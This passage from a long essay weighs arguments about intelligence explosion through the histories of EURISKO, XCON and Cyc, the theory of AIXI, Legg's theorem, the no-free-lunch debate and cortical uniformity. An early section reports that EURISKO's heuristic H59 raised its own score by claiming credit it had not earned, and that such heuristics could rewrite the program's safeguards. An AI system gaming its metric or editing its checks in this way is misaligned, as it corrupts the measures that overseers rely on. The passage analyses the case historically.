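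The wins are also weak evidence about naval strategy because, as Lenat openly acknowledged, EURISKO had found loopholes. Under the 1981 rules, a hit on the crew cut its number to the next lower power of ten. EURISKO designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so the first hit left 100, which was still enough. The runner-up in 1981 had a similar, less extreme fleet, which suggests that people could find some of the same weaknesses unaided. But the search was useful in circuit design, where EURISKO produced a compact three-dimensional element that performed two logical operations at once. About one in 500 of the plausible devices it examined was interesting.

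### Unearned credit and the end of improvement

One of the first heuristics that EURISKO created, H59, soon reached a Worth of 999. Lenat and his colleagues were excited until they found that H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers whenever the program recorded a promising conjecture. It had contributed nothing, but its score rose every time. EURISKO's heuristics could alter all of its code, including any safeguard the researchers might write, so Lenat finally put a small part of the program where the heuristics couldn't change it.

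Any system that improves itself has to measure improvement, and H59 shows that raising the measure can be easier than improving the system. People caught the error because they could read the rule, which was practical because the program was small and Lenat inspected it daily.

EURISKO improved itself in other ways, but only slightly. It had records describing 200 functions of Lisp, its programming language, and it sometimes sped up its own code by replacing a slow equality test with a faster one. Most such changes were useless or introduced bugs. Every attempt to let it revise its own control loop ended in bugs. Current systems that improve code use a learned model to propose changes, whereas EURISKO had only its rules and some random variation.

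EURISKO's results in mathematics give a rough idea of how strong its feedback was. Lenat gave it about fifty mathematical heuristics, condensed from AM's set. After about 500 hours it had found 200 interesting concepts, including 11 valuable new heuristics. None of the 11 was a powerful heuristic specific to the fields it was studying. If fifty heuristics yield 11 more, and those yield others at the same rate, k is about 0.2 and the total levels off at 64. This calculation is crude, because the old heuristics kept working and Lenat kept removing bad ones, but it puts the strength of EURISKO's feedback close to that of the compiler in Yudkowsky's example.

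Yudkowsky drew a similar conclusion in his debate with Hanson. He thought EURISKO might still be the most sophisticated self-improving AI ever built, and in one sense more recursive than people. But its changes were either blind or the product of simple rules, so each round of improvements led to too few further ones. He said it lacked insight, and took this as evidence that a system's access to its own rules is not enough for an intelligence explosion.

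Lenat also thought that EURISKO had run out of knowledge, but he meant common-sense knowledge. In WIRED's *CYC-O* (1994), he recalled noticing in about 1983 that a lack of common sense was holding back almost every branch of AI. He reasoned that people, unlike EURISKO, seldom run out of ideas because they can draw analogies from everything else they know. A doctor, for example, can compare fighting an infection to a general encircling an enemy. Adding a layer of rules for inventing rules might produce ten times as many discoveries, but the program would stop again once it exhausted that layer. He decided that somebody would have to supply the common-sense knowledge first.

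### The knowledge principle and XCON

Lenat and Edward Feigenbaum, a pioneer of expert systems, turned this view into the knowledge principle: a system performs a task well mainly because of how much it knows about the task, and only secondarily because of how it reasons. Knowledge here includes facts, methods, models and rules of thumb. They added that a system needs very broad knowledge so that it can handle surprises by falling back on general facts or on analogies with distant subjects.

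Commercial expert systems supported the first half of this claim. In 1980, the computer manufacturer Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) began using one called XCON, originally R1. Customers ordered DEC's machines as long lists of parts, and XCON checked that each list was complete and worked out how the parts should fit together. John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University had built it with about 750 rules and very simple reasoning. It saved DEC tens of millions of dollars a year.

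Keeping XCON good at its single job took a lot of work. By 1987 it had about 6,200 rules, and its maintainers had to change roughly half of them every year, or about a dozen every working day, as DEC's products changed. The rules also interacted, so changing one could disrupt others, and DEC's engineers had to devise a new way of organising them. XCON fits the better version of Kruel's argument, which is about separately tuned parts, though people did the tuning at DEC and a machine might work at a very different pace.

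### Cyc

Cyc was Lenat's attempt to supply the breadth that systems like XCON lacked. He planned to write down, in a formal logical language, the common knowledge that people rarely bother to state. Lenat (1995) gives the examples that people have to be awake to eat, and that half a lump of peanut butter is a lump of peanut butter, but half a table is not a table. With enough of these statements and rules for drawing conclusions from them, a program could work out things that nobody had told it.

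*Obituary for Cyc* (2025) recounts that Lenat spoke of priming a "knowledge pump". Once people had entered enough knowledge by hand, Cyc would be able to learn by reading ordinary text, and eventually by running its own experiments. The more it knew, the more easily it would learn. Lenat expected the pump to start working in the mid-1990s. He had thus planned a self-reinforcing rise in ability without any single principle of intelligence.

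According to the summary of *CYC*, the project had taken 100 person-years of work by 1995, and its staff had entered about a million common-sense statements covering some 100,000 concepts. WIRED's *One Genius’ Lonely Crusade to Teach a Computer Common Sense* (2016) reports 15 million rules. In *Cyc*, a highly critical retrospective, Liu puts the eventual total at 30 million rules, 2,000 person-years and 200 million dollars, or nearly seven dollars a rule.

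These totals allow a rough test of whether the pump worked. Up to 1995, the project produced about 10,000 statements per person-year. Between 1995 and Liu's totals, it added about 29 million statements in 1,900 person-years, or about 15,000 per person-year. The counts may not cover exactly the same kinds of statement. But a working pump should have multiplied output per person-year by hundreds or thousands as Cyc took over the reading, and it rose by only about half.

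Cyc did find customers. *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (MIT Technology Review, 2016) described it as ready for commercial use. At the time, the bank Goldman Sachs was using it to monitor its computer systems. The Cleveland Clinic had tried it in medical research, and a leaked document suggested that the US National Security Agency had used it to look for terrorist threats. These are respectable uses for a large expert system, but Liu finds no evidence of general intelligence in any of Cyc's work and says the secrecy of Lenat's company, Cycorp, made matters worse. The scientist and software developer Stephen Wolfram takes a more favourable view in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World* (2023). He calls Cyc "a magnificent experiment", though he never managed to use it himself, and thinks it showed the need to go beyond logic.

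### Hanson's defence

In 2008 Yudkowsky wrote in passing that Lenat had wasted his life on Cyc after EURISKO. Hanson answered with a post, "I Heart Cyc", which argued that anyone who thought Lenat had built the best self-improving AI should take seriously the lesson Lenat had learned from it. As Hanson understood it, the lesson was that architecture is overrated. AI systems learned slowly because they knew so little, and researchers made this worse by starting every project from scratch. People should therefore enter knowledge by hand until a system knew enough to ask good questions and read for itself. If architecture matters so little, an AI has less to gain from redesigning its own, and a sudden local explosion becomes less likely.

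Lenat's writings only partly support this reading. In a 1993 passage that Hanson quotes, Lenat and his colleague Ramanathan Guha call content the bottleneck and dismiss the rest as scaffolding. But ten years earlier, after seeing EURISKO's results, Lenat had ranked representation above new heuristics, and representation is a large part of what AI researchers mean by architecture.

Yudkowsky replied that Cyc contained almost no real knowledge. He proposed replacing every English name in the system with a random string of letters and seeing what it could still do. A chess program would play just as well, but he thought Cyc would be left with a little counting and some simple logic, because people reading its output had supplied the meaning of words like "Paris". He also argued that nobody can explain to a chimpanzee that Paris is the capital of France by teaching it to hold up signs in the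 right order, even though a chimpanzee's brain is far more sophisticated than Cyc. Hanson answered that a person couldn't hold a conversation either if their every word became a random string. He added that computers already did many things that chimpanzees cannot learn, so answering encyclopedia questions might be as good a place to start as any.

Language models have since made the test look less decisive. They too receive words as arbitrary code numbers, and a model trained on text in which every word had a consistent new label would learn the same patterns. A system can therefore do many useful things with symbols that begin without meaning, if it learns enough about how people use them. Cyc's problem was more likely that its statements were too few and too rigid, and that it could not add to them well on its own.

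Hanson also predicted that if knowledge was nearly as important as Lenat thought, serious AI projects would import Cyc's, since no other source came close to it in size, scope and integration. The leading systems instead got their common sense from enormous amounts of ordinary text, including much that Lenat had thought nobody would bother to write down. The knowledge principle has held up much better than the method of typing the knowledge in. The principle also fits badly with the idea that a short theory could make a machine intelligent by itself, because a learning algorithm without data has no knowledge of everyday things.

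### Combining narrow systems

Kruel argued in *Why an Intelligence Explosion might be a Low-Priority Global Risk* that even if expert systems beat people at particular tasks, it may not be possible to combine them effectively into a coherent agent. He thought a general mind would do each job less efficiently than a program built only for that job, because the general mind had to stay flexible while the program could settle on the best method. An ability would therefore become weaker when built into an agent. He described this as the difference between a tool and the ability of the agent that uses it.

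A thousand programs like XCON could have configured a thousand kinds of product, but none could have handled a request for anything else. Lenat hoped that Cyc's common sense would let expert systems share knowledge, but Cyc never became that common foundation. EURISKO is a partial exception because a few of its general rules were useful in several fields. Its rule about nearly extreme designs still worked after the tournament's rules changed, and a preference for symmetry that it had picked up in circuit design carried over to its fleets. However, these rules did not make the program competent in a new field until someone had described that field by hand.

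Kruel's point is a problem for his own forecast that AGI would come slowly, through the step-by-step optimisation of expert systems. If such systems do not combine, optimising them produces a large collection of good expert systems, and AGI has to come from somewhere else, perhaps at a different speed. His argument about efficiency is also easy to get around, because an agent can call on a separate program without absorbing it. The agents that formalised Fermat's Last Theorem relied on Lean to check their proofs, and Lean was just as precise with an AI using it.

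Something still has to decide which tool to use and what to do with the answer. Lenat wanted hand-written common sense to do this, but forty years of work did not produce a system that could. This is strong evidence against reaching general intelligence gradually by writing out the contents of a mind, but much weaker evidence against gradual progress in general. Engineers can improve a learning system through hundreds of small changes to its design, data and hardware without writing down anything it knows, and neither EURISKO nor Cyc tested that approach.

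## AIXI, a theory of intelligence in one equation

While Lenat tried to write down what a mind knows, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter described an ideal agent that starts with no facts about the world. This agent, AIXI, appeared in his 2000 paper *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* and follows a rule that fits on one line. If a single principle of intelligence means a short theory, AIXI is the strongest candidate so far.

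Ray Solomonoff, an American pioneer of AI, published a universal method of prediction in 1964. Hutter built the rule by combining this method with standard decision theory, in which an agent chooses the action with the highest expected reward.

### Predicting with every program at once

Solomonoff induction predicts the next symbol in a string of 0s and 1s. It treats every computer program that could be printing the string as a hypothesis. A program ℓ bits long starts with a weight of 2^(−ℓ), so each extra bit halves the weight. Programs drop out when their output doesn't match the symbols that appear. The prediction is the weighted average of what the remaining programs would print next.

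The weight of a program ℓ bits long, 2^(−ℓ), is the chance that random coin flips would spell out that program when fed into a universal computer, meaning one that can run any program. Shorter programs correspond to simpler explanations and get more weight, so the method is a form of Occam's razor, but it keeps every explanation that still fits the data.

Suppose there were only three programs, with lengths invented for the example:

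| Program | Output | Length | Starting weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 000000… | 3 bits | 1/8 |
| B | 010101… | 5 bits | 1/32 |
| C | 010111… | 8 bits | 1/256 |

The weights are in the ratio 32 : 8 : 1. All three programs start with 0, so the first symbol doesn't change the ratio. B and C predict that the second symbol will be 1, so 1 gets a probability of 9/41, or 22%. If a 1 appears, A drops out. B and C agree on the next two symbols. After 0101, the method gives a probability of 8/9, or 89%, to another 0, because B is three bits shorter than C and so has eight times the weight.

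The method learns quickly when the mixture includes all possible programs. The length of the shortest program that produces a sequence is its Kolmogorov complexity, K. *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2009) reproduces a proof that the squared differences between the predicted and true probabilities, added up over all time, have an expected total of at most K × ln 2. For a source with a complexity of 1,000 bits, that limit is about 693, however long the sequence is.

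K depends on the choice of universal computer, since a program that is short on one may be long on another. The difference is at most the length of an interpreter that lets one machine simulate the other. Theorists usually ignore this constant, but a 1,000-bit interpreter can change a program's starting weight by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰⁰, so two versions of AIXI can begin with very different expectations.

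### From prediction to action

AIXI acts in cycles. In each one it takes an action and then receives an observation and a reward, which is a number. Its hypotheses are programs that take the agent's actions as input and print observations and rewards. At time t it chooses:

aₜ = argmax{aₜ} Σ{oₜrₜ} … max{aₜ₊ₘ} Σ{oₜ₊ₘrₜ₊ₘ} (rₜ + … + rₜ₊ₘ) Σ{q} 2^(−ℓ(q))

The braces after each operator show what it ranges over.

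- a, o and r are an action, an observation and a reward. The subscript gives the cycle, and m is the number of cycles the agent looks ahead.
- q is any program that, given the actions a₁ to aₜ₊ₘ, prints exactly the observations and rewards o₁r₁ to oₜ₊ₘrₜ₊ₘ. Its length in bits is ℓ(q). The last sum is therefore Solomonoff's weight for one possible future, given everything that has happened so far.
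- The bracket is the total reward in that future.
- Each of the other Σ signs adds up the results for everything the world might send back, and each max picks the best action at that point. Argmax means the action that gives the largest total.

The equation has no separate term for curiosity, but AIXI still gathers information when doing so raises its expected reward. In one test problem that Veness and colleagues used, a tiger is behind one of two doors and a pot of gold is behind the other. The agent loses 100 points if it opens the tiger's door and gains 10 if it finds the gold. It can also listen, which loses 1 point and correctly indicates the tiger's door 85% of the time. An agent that opens a door at random expects to lose 45 points. If it listens once before opening a door, it still expects to lose 6.5 from opening it. If it listens twice and hears the tiger on the same side both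 times, it is 97% sure where the tiger is, and it expects to gain about 6.7 from opening the other door. An agent that maximises expected reward will therefore listen first.

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report whose authors include Hutter and his former student Shane Legg, explains that AIXI is optimal on average. No agent has a higher expected reward averaged over all computable environments, with simpler ones given more weight, though other agents may do better in a particular environment. Legg and Hutter had earlier turned this average into a measure of intelligence, on which AIXI scores highest by definition.

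Being best on average doesn't guarantee that AIXI will eventually act optimally in every computable environment. Researchers conjectured that it would, but *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) cites several proofs that it may not if its starting weights are badly chosen. For example, an agent might start out almost certain that any departure from its routine leads to disaster. It would then never try anything else, so it would never find out it was wrong. Adding a deliberate exploration strategy can fix this, but it makes the rule longer.

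### Why nobody can run it

Computing AIXI's weights exactly would require determining which of infinitely many programs print the history it has seen. Some programs print the first part correctly and then run on without printing anything more. Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can determine whether a program will eventually stop, and no general procedure can identify these programs either. A real computer can run more and more programs for longer and longer, and its estimate of the total weight will rise towards the true value, but there is no way to tell how much is still missing.

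Hutter also designed a computable version, AIXItl, which considers only programs shorter than l bits and runs each one for at most t steps per cycle. It follows the program with the best provable guarantee of reward. With a limit of 300 bits, barely enough for a line of text, there are about 10⁹⁰ programs to consider, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

### A version that plays Pac-Man

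Veness and colleagues built a version of AIXI that runs on an ordinary workstation. They replaced the set of all programs with a much smaller family of models that predict each bit of input from, at most, the 96 most recent bits. As in the original theory, simpler models get more weight. For planning, they adapted a search method that simulates random futures and uses most of its computation on the promising ones.

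They tested the program on eight small problems, including the tiger, mazes, tic-tac-toe against a random opponent and a poker game with three cards. It started each one without knowing the rules and came close to the best possible play. It needed about 500,000 cycles of practice for tic-tac-toe and 5 million for poker.

The hardest test was a version of Pac-Man with about 10⁶⁰ possible states. The agent could not see the maze. It received 16 bits of information per move, covering adjacent walls, the smell of nearby food, and any food or ghosts in a direct line of sight. Each cycle allowed about 67 million combinations of action, observation and reward, so there were roughly 2 × 10³¹ possible futures four moves ahead, of which the agent sampled 500. It learned to avoid walls, find food and run away from ghosts, but not to chase ghosts after eating a power pill, which makes them vulnerable.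 It also sometimes behaved erratically in long empty corridors.

This is decent evidence that the theory can guide a working program, and that one program can learn quite different games. But the researchers set its memory length, search depth and exploration rate separately for each problem. They also had to make it play random moves, because exploring as the theory prescribes would have taken too much computing power. They thought it unrealistic to expect the program to handle real images or sound. Most of AIXI's generality comes from considering every program, and the researchers had to give that up to build a version that could run.

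### Legg's theorem

In 2006 Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, proved in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* that no computable predictor is both simple and nearly universal.

In his definition, a predictor can learn a sequence if, from some point on, it guesses every next symbol correctly. It may use unlimited time, memory and data. Let K(p) be the length of the shortest program that does what predictor p does, and K(ω) the length of the shortest program that prints the infinite sequence ω. The theorem is:

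If p can learn every computable sequence ω with K(ω) ≤ n, then K(p) > n − c,

where c is a constant that does not depend on n or p. A predictor that can handle everything up to a given complexity must itself be about that complex.

To prove this, Legg constructs a sequence ω that p always predicts wrongly. He runs p with no data and writes down the opposite of its prediction. Then he runs p on that symbol, writes down the opposite of its next prediction, and continues this way forever. A program that prints ω needs only a copy of p and a few extra instructions to reverse the predictions, so K(ω) < K(p) + c. But if p can learn every sequence up to complexity n, then ω, which it cannot learn, must have complexity greater than n. Therefore K(p) + c > n.

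For example, suppose a predictor always guesses the symbol that has been more common so far, and guesses 0 when there is a tie. Legg's procedure then produces 101010…, a pattern that is easy to continue. Random guessing does not help much, since the procedure can always choose the symbol the predictor is less likely to guess.

Legg also described a predictor that nearly reaches this limit. It runs every program up to n bits long and predicts using one that matches the data so far. Its instructions are short, and almost all of its complexity lies in a single number of about n bits, the count of these programs that keep printing forever. The predictor needs this count to determine how many programs to wait for. A predictor can therefore be extremely complex in Legg's sense without having many separately designed parts, so the theorem gives little support to Kruel's suggestion that intelligence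 is modular.

Legg also showed that, for n above roughly 1,000, no standard system of mathematical axioms can prove that any particular predictor learns every sequence up to complexity n. He concluded that developing very general predictors must at some point become mainly experimental. Deep learning has also been largely experimental, but not because of this limit on proof.

### Taking in complexity from data

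Legg wrote that "elegant and highly general constructive theories of prediction simply do not exist". His theorem doesn't rule out a single principle of intelligence, because it is about learning every sequence of a given complexity, and his other results show that a simple predictor can learn a lot.

Suppose someone generates a random string of a million bits and repeats it forever. The sequence has a complexity of about a million bits, yet a short program that looks for repetition can learn it after seeing the string a few times, because it gets the million bits from the data. Legg proved the much stronger result that one short, fixed predictor can learn every sequence for which some program reaches the nth symbol in fewer than 2ⁿ steps, once n is large enough. At the hundredth symbol this allows about 10³⁰ steps, so in practice the predictor can learn any sequence a real computer could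 keep producing, and the sequences that need a complex predictor are practically impossible to compute.

This predictor is far too slow to use. After 100 symbols it has to run all programs of up to 100 bits for 2¹⁰¹ steps each, or around 10⁶⁰ steps in total. Legg also points out that his theorem still holds if complexity includes running time, so any predictor fast enough to be useful will fail on some sequences that take only slightly longer to compute than its own guesses. The obstacle to a simple universal learner is computing power, and a practical learner has to be good at the patterns that actually occur.

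*Learning Universal Predictors* (2024) describes neural networks trained to predict the output of programs run on universal computers. This training exposed the networks to a very wide range of patterns, and the results suggest that it can teach a network general strategies for prediction.

Alexander (2019), in *Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent*, measures an agent's intelligence by the infinite numbers, called ordinals, that it can recognise. He proves that an agent is strictly more intelligent than another if it knows the complete code for the other's knowledge and knows that everything in it is true. He takes this as evidence against an intelligence explosion, since a machine could not build a more intelligent successor that it knew this well. But people routinely train neural networks whose knowledge they cannot list or verify, so the condition seems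 easy to avoid.

### No free lunch

In 2017 François Chollet, the creator of the deep learning library Keras, published an essay called *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*. He argued that general intelligence does not exist, citing the "no free lunch" theorem, according to which no problem-solving algorithm beats random guessing when all possible problems count equally. Every intelligence is therefore specialised. An octopus is good at being an octopus and a human at being human, and Chollet doubted that a human brain in an octopus's body would survive for more than a few days. If intelligence depends on a particular body, upbringing and set of problems, he wrote, nobody can increase it without limit by tuning the brain alone. (He also argued that bottlenecks would limit what greater intelligence could achieve.)

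The theorem is easy to check in a small case. There are eight possible strings of three bits. After any two bits, the third is 0 in one string and 1 in another. If all eight are equally likely, every rule for guessing the third bit is right exactly half the time. In *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011), Tor Lattimore and Hutter identify the crucial assumption as the one that all possibilities are equally likely. Under that assumption, past data are no evidence about the future, so learning is impossible from the start.

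Yudkowsky made the same objection in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Someone who thinks all sequences of coin flips are equally likely will still put the probability of heads at 50% after seeing a thousand heads in a row. The real world is far more orderly than random coin flips. The charges electrons had yesterday are a good guide to their charges tomorrow, even on the Moon. People managed to function there although evolution never prepared them for it.

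He then compared four ways of predicting coin flips. A rule that always gives heads a 73% chance is perfect for a coin with exactly that bias. Laplace's rule of succession gives heads a probability of (M + 1)/(M + N + 2) after M heads and N tails. It does almost as well on that coin after a couple of hundred flips, and it also works for coins with any other bias. But it cannot detect an alternating pattern, which a person spots quickly. Solomonoff induction would find any pattern that a short enough program can produce. Each method is more general than the one before it, and none does much worse if the coin is fair. Chollet's theorem does not rule out generality in this sense, which means being good at learning many kinds of order.

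Yudkowsky replied to the octopus example that a mind needs some experience to adapt to a new body, but nobody had shown that it needs a lot. People learn to fly aeroplanes, and they could probably learn to control an octopus-like robot from a console. Chollet also argued that civilisation as a whole would create superhuman AI, and that neither a single person nor a single AI could design something smarter than itself. Yudkowsky answered with a chess game in which Garry Kasparov, then the world's best player, beat thousands of people who coordinated their moves online. The game shows that human brains combine inefficiently, but it is weak evidence about designing AI. Like Hanson's argument about small teams, Chollet's point matters less if the AI is a large population.

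Later work supports Yudkowsky on the main issue. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases in Machine Learning* (2023) argues that the problems people care about share much structure, and that neural networks tend to favour solutions with the same kind of structure. His reply does not answer a stronger version of the no-free-lunch result, however. According to *Absolutely No Free Lunches!* (2020), every learner fails on some task that another learner can master. Like Legg's theorem, this holds even if the world is orderly. But the tasks that a given learner fails on may never come up in practice.

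The argument resumed in December 2025, when the deep learning pioneer Yann LeCun dismissed the idea of general intelligence. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, as The Decoder reported in *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence complete BS and Deepmind CEO Hassabis fires back publicly*. Hassabis accepted that any finite system must specialise to some degree, but thought a general architecture could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Taken literally, his claim contradicts Legg's theorem that every computable learner fails on some computable sequence. The claim is much closer to the truth for sequences that a real computer could produce.

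*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder, LeCun and colleagues, 2026) proposes replacing the term AGI with a different goal, an AI that can learn to exceed people at anything important they do. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun wants to replace the AGI concept with superhuman adaptable intelligence*, the paper uses the no-free-lunch theorem to argue against definitions of AGI that claim true generality. However, designing AI is one of the important things people do, so a system that met the paper's definition could start Good's loop, whether or not anyone calls it general.

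### A theory without a recipe

Kruel objected to AIXI on the grounds that an abstract notion of intelligence "doesn't get you anywhere" in the real world. In *Why an Intelligence Explosion might be a Low-Priority Global Risk* he compared AIXI to showing that a computer could in principle simulate any physical process, which does not enable anyone to upload their mind. Real agents have limited computing power, so they cannot work everything out by induction and have to wait for slow feedback from their surroundings.

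Kruel was mostly right, though the Pac-Man program shows that "anywhere" is too strong. Veness and colleagues compare AIXI to other definitions of ideal behaviour that guide the design of algorithms without being algorithms. Genewein and colleagues compare it to thermodynamics, which does not explain how to build a modern engine. They also concede that modern AI has not come mainly from the theory. Researchers have had the equation since 2000 and no intelligence explosion has followed, so a short theory of intelligence is not enough to cause one.

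AIXI is also a poor model of a machine that improves itself. It learns about its environment, but the rule it follows never changes. No computer can run AIXI, so it does not appear in any of the computable worlds it considers and cannot represent itself as a physical machine that someone might upgrade or switch off. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* extends the theory to agents that are part of the world they predict. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) simplifies the theory with an agent that predicts the total reward following each action without modeling the environment. If that approach works at scale, most of the principle is prediction.

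*From AGI to ASI* uses the theory mainly as an upper limit. It places artificial superintelligence (ASI) on a scale between AGI, which has roughly the ability of a median person, and AIXI. An ASI should reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem. Some algorithms approach AIXI as they get more computing power, which suggests that intelligence can keep rising well past the human level. But the simplest of these algorithms need very rapidly growing amounts of computing power for steady gains.

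The authors also see a link between AIXI and language models. Predicting text well requires finding the regularities in it, so training a large network to predict much of the internet can count as a limited approximation of Solomonoff induction. They think adding planning to such a predictor might lead to ASI without any fundamental theoretical obstacle, though they call the arguments incomplete. Current models still have trouble learning continually and planning reliably.

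None of this leads Genewein and colleagues to expect one decisive discovery. They attribute gains in training efficiency largely to many small changes, and they describe four routes to ASI that could operate together: more computing power and data, new kinds of algorithm, large groups of cooperating AIs, and recursive improvement. They find no historical precedent for forecasting recursive improvement. Progress might explode or soon run out, and they cannot predict which from the upper limit alone.

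## The human brain: one algorithm or many parts

No machine can run AIXI, but the human brain is a working general intelligence. If one learning algorithm produces most of the brain's abilities, a single principle of intelligence exists and engineers might be able to copy it. If the brain is a collection of separately evolved parts, Kruel was right to suspect that intelligence is modular, and a machine built on the same plan would need many separate improvements. Most of the argument concerns the cortex, the folded outer sheet of the brain, which people use to see, speak, plan and reason.

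### Is the cortex the same all over?

In the 1970s the American neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle proposed that all parts of the cortex perform basically the same operation. On this view, the visual cortex handles vision only because its input comes from the eyes, and the auditory cortex would handle vision too if it received that input.

The evidence was mainly anatomical. Nearly all of the cortex has six layers, and Mountcastle thought it consisted of many copies of one narrow column of cells. *Laying the foundations for a theory of consciousness* (2024), which accepts this view, puts a typical column at 80 to 140 neurons and 0.02 to 0.06 millimetres across. As brains grew during evolution, they gained columns, but the columns stayed the same size.

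Recent neuroscience gives more support to a common layout across the cortex than to identical columns. *A ubiquitous spectrolaminar motif of local field potential power* (2024) reports that electrical activity varies from layer to layer in a similar way across the primate cortex. But according to *Developing Concepts for Neuroscience* (2026), columns have no clear boundaries, cells in the same column often respond to different things, and the arrangement varies between species. A newer concept, the canonical microcircuit, avoids the first two problems by describing only how the layers connect. Its wiring diagram comes from the visual cortex of cats, and it is not yet known whether it holds in other species.

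The mix of cells also differs across the cortex. *Distribution of calbindin-positive neurons across areas and layers* (2024) found that the density of one type of neuron in marmosets, which are small monkeys, ranges from 5,000 to 30,000 per cubic millimetre depending on the cortical area. Larger brains have more kinds of area. *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex* (2024) reports 10 to 15 kinds in mammals with small brains and nearly 200 in humans.

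These differences could reflect different algorithms or different settings of one algorithm. Two artificial networks, for example, can use the same learning rule with different numbers of units. Nobody knows what the cortical circuit computes, so anatomy alone cannot show which explanation is right.

### Rewired ferrets and blind people

The best-known test of Mountcastle's idea used newborn ferrets. In 2000 a team led by the neuroscientist Mriganka Sur reported that it had redirected nerve fibres from the animals' eyes to a relay station that normally feeds the auditory cortex. As the ferrets grew, their auditory cortex developed patches of cells that responded to lines at particular angles. This arrangement is typical of the visual cortex, though the ferrets' version was less orderly. After training, the ferrets responded to lights through the auditory cortex, and they largely lost this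 ability when researchers destroyed that area.

Makin and Krakauer (2023), in *Against cortical reorganisation*, accept these results but deny that one area took over another's function. To accept that it had, they would want to see a new input, a new computation, and behaviour that depends on the new computation. The ferrets only had to tell a light from a sound, which doesn't require sensitivity to angles. Makin and Krakauer think genes largely fix the organisation of the cortex and experience strengthens or weakens what is already there. For example, when a stroke destroys the patch of a mouse's cortex that handles one whisker, neighbouring cells do not switch to that whisker. Cells that already responded to it can respond more strongly, but only if the mouse has to rely on it.

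This criticism weakens Mountcastle's idea less than it might seem to. Sur's colleagues suggested that the primary sensory areas "perform certain similar, stereotypical operations on input regardless of modality". If the auditory cortex can handle vision without changing how it works, it must have been similar to the visual cortex from the start. But this argument applies only to the first cortical stages of sight and hearing, so we can infer little from it about planning or grammar.

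*Functional reorganization of the visual cortex in blindness* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes some visual areas that keep their usual function in blind people but use another sense. For instance, an area that responds to visual motion in sighted people responds to moving sounds and touches in blind people. Other areas seem to take on a new function. In people born blind, the visual cortex responds more strongly to sentences with more complex grammar, and people with stronger responses do better on grammar tasks. It also responds to the difficulty of mathematical problems. These effects are generally weaker or less specific in people who lost their sight as adults.

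Xiao and colleagues doubt that stronger existing connections can fully explain this, although they agree that nobody has conclusively shown a new computation. The results make it more likely that cortex can do quite different jobs if it receives the right input early enough, but they do not show that it can do every job equally well.

### Universal learner or society of mind

In 2015 Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and neuroscience on LessWrong, used the ferret experiments to argue that the brain is a universal learning machine. He thought people are born with the machinery for learning and reward, a rough initial layout and a small library of simple circuits. They learn everything else, in his view, including how to recognise faces and plan movements. He also cited blind people who find their way by clicking their tongues and listening to the echoes, which they process partly in the visual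 cortex.

The rival theory is evolved modularity, whose best-known advocates are the evolutionary psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby. They see the mind as a set of mechanisms that evolved to solve particular problems our ancestors faced. Every known culture has music, verbs, pronouns and swear words. Functions also tend to sit in the same places in everyone's brain. Damage to one place can leave someone unable to recognise faces but otherwise able to see. *Precision Functional Mapping of the Individual Human Brain Near Birth* (2025) mapped distinct cortical areas in individual newborns, who have had little time to learn anything.

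The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky held a similar view. In his "society of mind" theory, intelligence comes from many simple processes that differ widely, rather than from a single principle.

Cannell replied that regions end up in the same places because their inputs arrive in the same places. The visual cortex, for example, forms where signals from the eyes come in. On this view, damage causes specific disabilities because it destroys what the person had learned there, just as damaging a disk destroys the files on it. When a commenter asked why another region does not take over, Cannell answered that this often happens after a stroke, but that the person has to relearn what was lost. Recovery is often incomplete, so the commenter's point still has some force.

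The two theories overlap. In Cannell's theory, the brain has an innate layout and innate rewards, and a modular mind could include a powerful general learner. For an intelligence explosion, the important difference is how many abilities one improvement would affect. If most abilities depend on a shared learner, improving that learner would improve most of them together.

Even so, in *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, Cannell argues against the idea that AI could go from the ability of one person to that of a whole civilisation within days or hours. This is partly because he thinks the brain is already close to the physical limits of efficiency, which would leave less room for a clever redesign.

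### Nielsen's genome calculation

Michael Nielsen, whose three-step estimate of the chance of a Singularity appeared earlier, tried to measure how complicated the brain's design could be. He did this in *Is there a simple algorithm for intelligence?*, an appendix to his textbook *Neural Networks and Deep Learning*. The calculation has four steps:

1. Human and chimpanzee DNA differ at about 125 million base pairs, the "letters" of the genetic code, out of roughly 3 billion.
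2. There are four possible letters, so each carries two bits of information. The total difference is 250 million bits.
3. Nobody knows how much of this affects the brain. Nielsen assumes half, or 125 million bits.
4. English text carries about one bit per letter, so this is equivalent to 25 million words, or about 30 copies of the King James Bible.

The brain's wiring is far more complicated. It has about 100 trillion connections, and describing each with ten numbers would take some 70 quadrillion bits, over half a billion times as many. The genome therefore cannot list the connections. It can specify only a general architecture and rules for growth and learning, and the rest must come from development and experience.

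This is a good reason to reject the pessimistic view that nobody could understand intelligence without understanding all 100 trillion connections. It is much weaker evidence for a single principle, because 125 million bits could describe many separate parts. That is enough for 25,000 words on each of a thousand different modules, or for about 390,000 lines of computer code at 40 characters per line and eight bits per character.

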